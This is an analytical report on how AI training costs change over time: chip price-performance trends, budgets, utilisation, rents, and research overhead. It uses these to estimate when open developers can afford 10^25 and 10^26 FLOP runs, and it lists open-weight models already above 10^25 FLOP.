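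operations per dollar = speed × working life / price

If chip speed doubles while price and working life stay the same, operations per dollar also double, with no further gain to multiply by. To get the growth in operations per dollar, a forecaster has to divide the growth in speed by the growth in chip prices.

In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI divides growth in chip speed by growth in chip price. It expects the speed of leading chips to grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a range of 1.3 to 1.6, and their price by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2, so that performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3. If speed grew by a factor of only 1.3 and price by 1.2, a dollar would buy 8% more performance each year. The doubling times of 2.3 and 2.5 years come from different sets of chips, but they are consistent if chip prices rise by about 2.4% a year.

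A forecaster can make the same mistake with the length of the run. Epoch AI calculates a run's compute by multiplying the purchase cost of the cluster by its speed per dollar and by the length of the run. In its median projection, that length initially grows by about 13% a year. This calculation works for a developer that owns its cluster, because it pays once and can then run the machines for longer. But a developer that rents by the hour pays for every extra day, so longer runs don't lower its cost per operation.

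Another mistake is to treat the growth of training compute as a hardware trend. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. The compute a dollar buys therefore grows about 1.43-fold a year, doubling every 1.9 years, which is within the range of the chip studies. Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending.

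Chip speed still affects how a developer carries out a run. With chips twice as fast, a team could train a 10^25 FLOP model in 90 days on about 1,600 chips instead of 3,250. A smaller cluster is easier to connect and keep running, but the run costs less only if the faster chip rents for less than twice as much.

### Budgets that grow

Few developers keep the same budget for 18 years. If the budget doubles every S years, it reaches B × 2^(t/S) after t years while the cost falls to C × 2^(−t/T). Setting the two equal gives

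waiting time = log₂(C / B) / (1/T + 1/S)

The two terms in the denominator are how many times a year the price halves and how many times a year the budget doubles. With T at 2.5 years, the price halves 0.4 times a year. If the $1 million budget also doubles every year, the gap closes at 1.4 doublings a year, and 10^26 FLOP is about 5 years away instead of the 18 with a fixed budget.

| Growth of a $1 million budget | Wait for 10^25 FLOP | Wait for 10^26 FLOP | Budget on reaching 10^26 |
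|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 years | 17.8 years | $1 million |
| 20% a year | 5.7 years | 10.8 years | $7 million |
| Doubles every year | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | $34 million |
| Grows 3.5-fold every year | 1.7 years | 3.2 years | $57 million |

A $1 million project that doubles its budget every year reaches 10^26 FLOP early mainly because its budget grows. By then it must spend $34 million on a single run, which few universities or volunteer groups could do. The last row uses the growth rate of frontier training costs on Epoch AI's dashboard. Some companies' spending does grow that fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both companies have revenue and investors to pay for it, so their growth rates are a poor guide to how fast a public grant will grow.

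The faster a budget grows, the less the hardware trend matters. With a fixed budget of $1 million, assuming a doubling time of 2.95 years instead of 1.7 delays 10^26 FLOP by nine years. If the budget doubles every year, the delay is ten months. For the largest runs, Epoch AI also found more uncertainty about spending than about hardware. Its uncertainty about hardware and the length of runs spans a factor of 3 to 10, while its scenarios for the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of about 33.

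Even frontier developers can't keep doubling their budgets forever. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, with better price-performance contributing a factor of only 1.4. If spending keeps growing at its recent pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The second figure would be unaffordable, according to the essay, unless AI has become much more capable by then. Once spending levels off, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves, 1.4-fold a year. By the essay's calculation, it would then take another 22 years to repeat the roughly 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028.

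The same arithmetic applies to a small developer whose funding grows for a while and then levels off. Suppose the $1 million budget doubles every year for three years, then stays at $8 million. The developer passes 10^25 FLOP during the third year, but once its budget stops growing, it can only get closer to 10^26 as compute costs fall. It reaches 10^26 after about 10 years, twice as long as it would have taken with continued growth.

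### Errors in the starting cost and the budget

The date depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so getting that cost wrong by a factor of two moves the date by exactly one doubling time. If the cost of compute halves every 2.5 years, a developer whose run costs twice the assumed amount will cross either threshold 2.5 years later.

Utilisation alone can cause an error of that size. Epoch AI assumes a range of 20% to 60%, based on past training runs. With an H100 at $2 an hour and 2.5 years per halving, that range gives:

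| Utilisation | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Wait for 10^25 with $10 million | Wait for 10^25 with $1 million | Wait for 10^26 with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $28 million | 3.7 years | 12.0 years | 20.3 years |
| 40% | $14 million | 1.2 years | 9.5 years | 17.8 years |
| 60% | $9 million | none | 8.1 years | 16.4 years |

The start-up could afford a 10^25 FLOP run today if its engineers achieved 60% utilisation, but at 20% it would have to wait until 2030. Utilisation also depends on the number format. Epoch AI notes that its starting point could describe a 16-bit run at 50% or an 8-bit run at 25%, since both perform the same number of operations per second. A forecaster who doubles the peak speed for 8-bit training should therefore not assume that utilisation will stay at 40%.

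NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The figure has an asterisk because it assumes sparsity, which makes it twice the 989 trillion used here. Anyone who misses the asterisk would put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at $7 million and every crossing date 2.5 years too early.

Rents also differ between developers. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year H100 contracts in March 2026 cost between $2.00 and $2.70 an hour. Two developers at opposite ends of that range would reach the same threshold about a year apart. A project that paid the median advertised rent of mid-October, $3.53, would reach it two years later than the date in the table.

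The choice of budget matters more than any of these. Lowering it from $10 million to $1 million adds 3.3 halvings, or 8.3 years at the 2.5-year rate. The rent would have to rise from $2 to $20 an hour to cause the same delay.

### The rate and its confidence interval

By contrast, the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of halvings still to come. The $10 million start-up needs only half a halving to reach 10^25 FLOP, so using a doubling time of 2.95 years instead of 1.7 delays the date by about seven months. For the $1 million project reaching 10^26 FLOP, the same change delays it by nine years.

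Epoch AI's 2022 study gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years for its doubling time. Putting both ends into the formula gives 16.0 to 19.4 years for the $1 million project to reach 10^26 FLOP. This does not mean that the crossing has a 95% chance of falling within that range.

The interval covers only the average rate of improvement. Developers buy individual chips, which lie above or below the fitted line, so a forecast should also allow for this scatter. An interval that treats the 470 GPUs as independent is also too narrow, because many belong to the same product generation and share a design and a manufacturing process.

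More importantly, the regression assumes that a single straight line describes the whole period, and extending that line to 2044 assumes that the trend will continue. That date is 23 years after the last chip in the data, which cover only 15 years. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that the study did not attempt to project future price-performance.

Epoch AI's revisions give a better idea of the uncertainty. Its headline doubling times range from 1.7 years, for recent sales, to about 2.6 years, the figure for leading AI chips when Epoch introduced its hardware database. At those rates, the $1 million project would reach 10^26 FLOP in 12.1 or 18.8 years, a range almost twice as wide as the one from the 2022 confidence interval. Each estimate covers a different set of chips, and regression can't determine which set best represents what a developer will be able to buy in the 2030s.

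Errors in the cost and the rate can also reinforce each other. If the $1 million project achieves 60% utilisation, pays $1.70 an hour and sees prices halve every 1.7 years, it reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 5 years and 10^26 in about 11. If it achieves 20% utilisation, pays $3.53 an hour and sees prices halve every 2.95 years, it takes about 17 and 26 years. Neither combination is especially likely, but every input comes from a published measurement or estimate.

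### Breaks in the trend

How far a sudden price change shifts the crossing date depends on what prices do afterwards. If rental prices jump by 40% and then resume their old decline from the higher level, every crossing comes about 1.2 years later. If the jump reverses, dates more than a few years away hardly move. If prices stop falling for five years, the crossing comes five years later.

H100 rents show how quickly a trend can fail. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines rents across cloud companies with a survey of contracts, fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. Extending that decline would have given a forecast of about $2.00 for March 2026, but the index was $2.80 that month. Rents on one-year contracts never fell as steeply. The midpoint of their usual range went from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026, a rate at which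 rents would take nearly nine years to halve.

Advertised rents have also failed to follow the hardware trend. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks a group of chips dating from 2020 to 2023, including the H100. Their median rent rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, whereas halving every 2.5 years would have lowered it to about $0.76. The comparison is rough because the mix of chips and providers changes from month to month.

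H100 rents rose, although SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to drop considerably once Nvidia's cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips arrived. Rents rose partly because server makers raised their prices by more than their memory costs had increased, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new data centres. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so their price per operation had not fallen.

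Having the money also doesn't guarantee access to the chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were sold out. The $1 million project in this example needs about 230 chips.

A small developer's costs therefore depend partly on what much larger companies do. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that doubling the speed at which the world adds computing capacity more than doubles the cost of adding it. One reason is that a new chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. When the largest companies expand quickly, computation may become more expensive for a university even as chips improve.

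A break could also bring the dates forward. In the discussion below *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter expected most of Nvidia's profit margin to disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30% to 60%. A reply said the avoidable margin was at most 60% of a system's cost. If renters received the full benefit of a 60% cut, the $1 million project would reach each threshold 3.3 years sooner. But the margin can disappear only once, so later halvings would not come any faster.

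### Physical limits

Ordinary chips need some minimum amount of energy for each operation. *GATE* cites an estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu that CMOS, the standard transistor technology, can reach at most 4 × 10^15 operations per joule. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives up to 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100. Efficiency could therefore improve by a factor of about 2,900, or 11.5 doublings. At Rahman's rate of one doubling every two years, chips would reach the limit after about 23 years.

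The $1 million project depends on some of this improvement. At the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, the chips in a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 49 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $5 million, five times the project's budget. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the energy efficiency of machine-learning hardware doubled every three years, slower than Rahman's rate. Even at that slower rate, the electricity would cost only about $80,000 by the time the project could afford the chips.

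Progress might slow long before it reaches the limit. In *GATE*, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to the number of doublings left before the limit, so growth is half as fast when half the doublings are left. If operations per dollar also had 11.5 doublings left and an initial doubling time of 2.5 years, the $1 million project would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11.6 years instead of 9.5, and 10^26 in about 28 years instead of 18. This calculation is only an illustration, because prices depend on manufacturing costs and profit margins as well as energy.

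## What training runs cost and who can pay

Since 2016, growing budgets have increased the compute of the largest training runs far more than falling chip prices have. The evidence comes from estimates of what past runs cost and, since early 2026, from the financial accounts of AI companies that have gone public or plan to. Those accounts also give a better idea of what open developers can spend.

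### The 2024 cost study

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

Their main method treats the developer as the owner of its chips. Chips lose value as better ones come out, and the method charges a run for the value they lose while it lasts:

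cost of a run ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 comes from assuming that a chip's value halves about every 2.15 years, which leaves it worth 72% of its price after one year. That rate is Epoch AI's price-performance trend for machine-learning chips, so the cost estimate already includes the hardware trend. For an H100 system that costs $45,000 with its servers and networking, the formula gives about $1.66 per hour before electricity.

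The second method multiplies the chip-hours by what cloud companies charged for the same chip at the time. Its estimates are about twice as high, on average, as those from the first method. Cottier and colleagues think they are too high for frontier developers, who own their hardware or negotiate prices privately, but they may be more accurate for a small developer who pays list prices.

The two methods give nearly the same growth rate. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year under the first (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold under the second (2.1 to 3.1). When the researchers left out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices they had to estimate, the first method gave a growth rate of about 3-fold a year.

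A developer that can't rent a large cluster has to buy one, and neither method measures that up-front cost. The hardware for GPT-4's final training run cost $800 million to buy, but the run cost about $40 million in lost chip value and electricity, because it used up only a small part of the hardware's useful life.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of it, research staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Halving the price of hardware would therefore cut the total by only about a quarter to a third.

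### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They start from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and assume that costs grow 2.4 times a year.

Published cost estimates have risen more slowly than that forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database and finds that it grew roughly tenfold in the three years and four months between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about a doubling every year. The forecast implied about 18-fold growth by then. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, an analysis from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, cites Epoch AI's estimates of $218 million for xAI's Grok 3 and $334 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both from 2025.

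But the published record may be missing the most expensive runs. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that Epoch AI, which published it, has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Company statements don't fill the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but later said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

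Anthropic could probably afford such a run by now. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If a tenth of that went to final training runs, Anthropic spent about $590 million on them in six months. The filing doesn't break this spending down by model, so we can't tell from it whether the forecast has come true.

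### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. That growth is the product of cheaper hardware, more spending and longer runs, so their contributions are easiest to compare in doublings per year. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year. If the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years, cheaper hardware contributes 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 doublings a year, or a fifth of the total. With fivefold growth, its share is 17%.

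Cottier and colleagues report that the purchase cost of the hardware used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the length of training runs by a factor of 1.2 a year.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation (cost halves every 2.5 years) | 1.32 times | 0.40 | 20% |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 1.32 | 66% |
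| Longer runs | 1.2 times | 0.26 | 13% |
| All combined | 3.96 times | 1.98 | 99% |

The close fit is partly luck. Cottier and colleagues note that dividing their 2.4-fold growth in run costs by the growth in run length gives only twofold growth in hardware spending, because different models appear in each analysis. With that figure, the combined growth is 3.2-fold, which leaves part of the increase in compute unexplained. Some of it probably comes from the move from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit training, which the 2.5-year rate doesn't include. Even if the cost of computation halved every 1.7 years, the fastest of Epoch AI's estimates, the falling cost would explain only 29% of fourfold growth.

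*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.32 a year, doubling every 2.5 years. In 2022, Epoch AI found the same rate for ordinary graphics cards, using a dataset that has little in common with this one.

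Pilz and colleagues also split the annual growth in AI supercomputer performance into a 1.6-fold increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold increase in speed per chip. Chip prices rose too, so cheaper computation explains about 30% of the growth in performance and higher spending explains the rest. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the researchers consider its overall distribution broadly representative.

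Training runs can't keep getting longer. Hardware and training methods improve during a run, so beyond a certain length, according to Epoch AI's model, a developer would do better to wait and start later with the improved ones.

Frontier companies increase their training compute faster than other developers because they keep spending more. Compute for frontier training runs grows fourfold each year, so it increases tenfold in 20 months. A developer with a fixed budget, relying only on the cost of compute halving every 2.5 years, needs 8.3 years for the same increase.

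Frontier spending has continued to rise. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, mostly because the company tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres each year. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) analyses Anthropic's expansion and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier compute growth. Anthropic's backers are unusual in that Amazon and Google both invest in the company and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its share sale could raise as much as $100 billion.

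### The bill beyond the final run

A developer usually runs many smaller experiments before its final training run, testing ideas at increasing scale. It also generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share of that spending.

Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Their new evidence came from two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over four quarters with the models it released one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model before releasing it. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars,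 assuming rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main training, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
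| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from others, not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The assumed utilisation for reinforcement learning is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make the same computation more expensive.

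These are shares of spending, and final training's share of operations is probably higher. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs and after failures, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that the whole development of a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, whereas Denain and Wu's shares imply 4.4 to 10 times. The first estimate covers the work on one model, while the second covers all of a company's research in a year, including ideas that may benefit later models or none.

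Crossing dates depend heavily on whether a budget covers only the final training run or all research compute. If the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years, the illustrative start-up would reach 10^25 FLOP in 1.2 years by spending its whole $10 million on the final run. If the $10 million had to cover all of its research compute, and the final run got between 9.6% and 22.6% of it, the wait would be between 6.6 and 9.7 years.

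That may be too pessimistic for a developer that follows others, since it can in principle learn from the leaders which methods work and skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide the question.

Some of what Denain and Wu treat as research also counts towards the European threshold, which includes the generation of private synthetic data.

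### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it as the price of building a model close to the frontier.

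DeepSeek-V3's training run was cheap mainly because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The price per operation was ordinary. At that price, 10^25 FLOP would cost $17 million, slightly more than the $14 million calculated for H100s at 40% utilisation.

If DeepSeek split its compute spending the way the three companies above did, $5.6 million for the final run would imply $25 million to $58 million for all research compute. This estimate is rough because it compares one model's run with a year of releases, and it excludes salaries.

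Cost estimates also depend on the assumed rental price of GPUs. *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, which added further training to V3, cost about $12 million. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft on the same subject, gives the same $12 million for 3 million H800-hours, or $4 an hour. At DeepSeek's own figure of $2 an hour, the cost would be $6 million.

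### What open developers can spend

The largest companies that publish models can afford training runs at either threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned computing power equivalent to 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of it for about 31 hours.

The listed Chinese laboratories have much less to spend. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on research compute over the periods in the table. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they can't easily catch up using their own revenue.

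Still, these laboratories are close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $26 million, using the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for rental prices and utilisation. MiniMax or Z.ai could have paid for one by spending a year's budget for final training runs on a single model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $260 million, more than either company's entire spending on research compute.

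Western start-ups that publish weights depend on investors. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, many times the $140 million that 10^26 FLOP costs at $2 per H100-hour, though the money must also cover staff, products and running models for customers. Arcee, an American start-up, reported spending less than $20 million on Trinity-Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, including data and staff, which most published figures leave out. A 2025 award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia gives AI2 $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year for all its costs.

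*AI's Never Just One Thing* gives estimates for several large and medium-sized open models:

| Model and developer | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, AI2 | $2.75 million | Reported chips and training time, at $2 per H100-hour |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek | $12 million | V3's reported training time plus later data |
| Qwen3-32B, Alibaba | $16 million | OLMo's cost scaled up to Qwen's larger dataset |
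| Trinity-Large, Arcee | Under $20 million | Developer's total, including data and staff |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI | Up to $35 million | Extrapolation from other open models |

Only AI2, DeepSeek and Arcee disclosed enough to support these estimates, and any error in their figures carries over to the other two rows. Even so, around $10 million seems about right for a serious open laboratory's final training run. The top of the range, $35 million, is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

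### Public supercomputers

The volunteers who trained BLOOM in 2022 had a grant worth about €3 million in computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The grant also had to cover their experiments.

Some governments now support much larger runs. A group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The run took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $9 million at $2 per H100-hour. South Korea's government helped fund K-EXAONE, a model with 236 billion parameters, as part of its policy to build national AI capacity, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*. Projects like these have the budget of a start-up, so $1 million understates what a determined government can provide.

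Public supercomputers are large enough for bigger training runs. Switzerland's Alps system has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly ten months to reach 10^26. But Alps also serves climate scientists, physicists and many other users, and few allocation committees would give one project the whole machine for most of a year.

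Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading public computing systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles every two years. The public sector's share of total performance in their data fell from about 60% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

### Training over the internet

A group without a supercomputer can pool chips in different places, but ordinary training needs very fast connections between them. After every step, the machines have to combine the corrections they have calculated for the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each machine's corrections take up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 160 seconds, while the calculation itself may take only a few seconds.

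In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then share only the net changes in their parameters, average them, and continue from the updated model. Compressing the changes before sending them reduces the traffic further.

In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, one of the largest such runs, followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute grew roughly eightfold between the two runs, which were 16 months apart. That is about as fast as frontier training compute has grown, but two runs can't establish a trend,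 and 10^25 FLOP is about 21 times what Covenant-72B used.

Pooling compute changes who pays for a run without making the computation cheaper. Covenant-72B's training would have cost about $670,000 at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, well within the $1 million budget for a volunteer project. Pooling also excludes most home computers, because in methods like DiLoCo every site normally holds a full copy of the model and the extra numbers that training requires. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.2 terabytes for 72 billion parameters, which is the memory of roughly fifteen H100s.

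Power limits may also lead companies to adopt similar techniques. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. They suggest that developers could instead spread a training run across several locations.

### Export controls

Chinese developers may be unable to buy the chips they need even if they have the money. In October 2022, the United States began to require a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections to other chips. A second rule in October 2023 dropped connection speed as a criterion, so the H800 needed a licence too.

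Weaker chips make each operation more expensive. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation than usual because the H800 moves data more slowly. At $2 per hour, their range of 15% to 35% puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP between $16 million and $37 million, compared with $14 million at 40%. If the cost of computation halves every 2.5 years, a developer with a fixed budget would reach 10^25 FLOP 3.5 years later at the $37 million cost than at the $14 million cost.

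The waiting-time formula assumes that any developer with enough money can buy the chips that make computation cheaper, which isn't true under a sales ban. A developer who can't buy new generations of chips benefits only if older chips, domestic chips or rented capacity also become cheaper. In January 2025, the United States added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to export American technology to the company, even if it raises more money by selling shares in Hong Kong.

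Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by renting chips abroad, because rules on shipping chips don't automatically stop a company from using them in another country over the internet. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. Pilz and colleagues report that the United States hosts about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in their data and China 15%, but caution that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. A Chinese laboratory that relies on rented chips abroad can therefore reach a threshold sooner than China's own stock of chips would suggest, as long as its suppliers and their governments allow it.

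## Which open models have already crossed the lines

The first open-weight model above 10^25 FLOP came out in June 2024, fifteen months after OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By August 2025 there were at least four. No open-weight model appears to have passed 10^26, though Elon Musk has promised to publish one that would. The 2026 releases are harder to place relative to these thresholds, because the largest have trillions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token.

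### Four models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The version from about mid-2025 has 33 entries. It counts each base model once, however many adapted versions other people have made. Most of the 33 are closed, but the weights of four are now public:

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Licence |
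|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | NVIDIA Open Model License |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Mistral Research License |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | xAI Community License |

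The compute figures for Nemotron-4 and Llama 3.1 are the most reliable, because both are dense models whose developers published the number of parameters and training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 times the parameters times the tokens. NVIDIA trained 340 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

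It is less certain that Mistral Large 2 crossed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had to estimate its training compute from details of an earlier Mistral model, information about the training cluster and benchmark scores. The estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies that Mistral trained the 123-billion-parameter model on about 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used that summer. If the true figure is less than about half the estimate, the model is below the threshold.

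Epoch estimated Grok-2's training compute from the length of the training run, xAI's available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (Çıtak, 2025) reported the release of the weights on 25 August 2025. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as xAI's best of the previous year, but the weights on Hugging Face are named Grok 2. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 268 billion parameters and eight experts. If the published version had extra training after the original Grok-2, its total compute would be somewhat higher than Epoch's figure.

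The licences differ most in what they let other developers do. NVIDIA's allows commercial use and lets people train new models on Nemotron's outputs. Meta's also allows commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out must ask for permission. Mistral's covers only research and other non-commercial work. xAI's terms make Grok-2 free for research and non-commercial projects and require commercial users to follow the company's guidelines, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model with its weights*. They also forbid using Grok-2 to develop or train other large models, so a start-up couldn't distil it into a competitor.

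NVIDIA, Meta and Mistral released their models within six weeks of each other in the summer of 2024. Over the following year, Epoch's list gained more than a dozen closed models but no newly trained open one. Grok-2 was already a year old when xAI released its weights.

### How Epoch AI infers undisclosed compute

Most developers on the list did not publish enough information to calculate their models' training compute directly, so Epoch AI had to find candidates and then estimate their compute. It reviewed all the recent releases of seven companies with enough hardware for a training run of this size, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance. For other developers, it searched public leaderboards, two of them Chinese, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models already known to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

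Epoch estimates a language model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark on which the model has a score, Epoch fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. The curve is S-shaped because scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near the maximum. Epoch uses the curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median of the estimates across benchmarks.

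Newer models reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the training compute of a new one. Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

It then tested the method on models whose compute it knew, estimating each one from a fit to the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a 10^24 FLOP model from a 10^26 one, but not to decide cases near a threshold. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3.1 405B.

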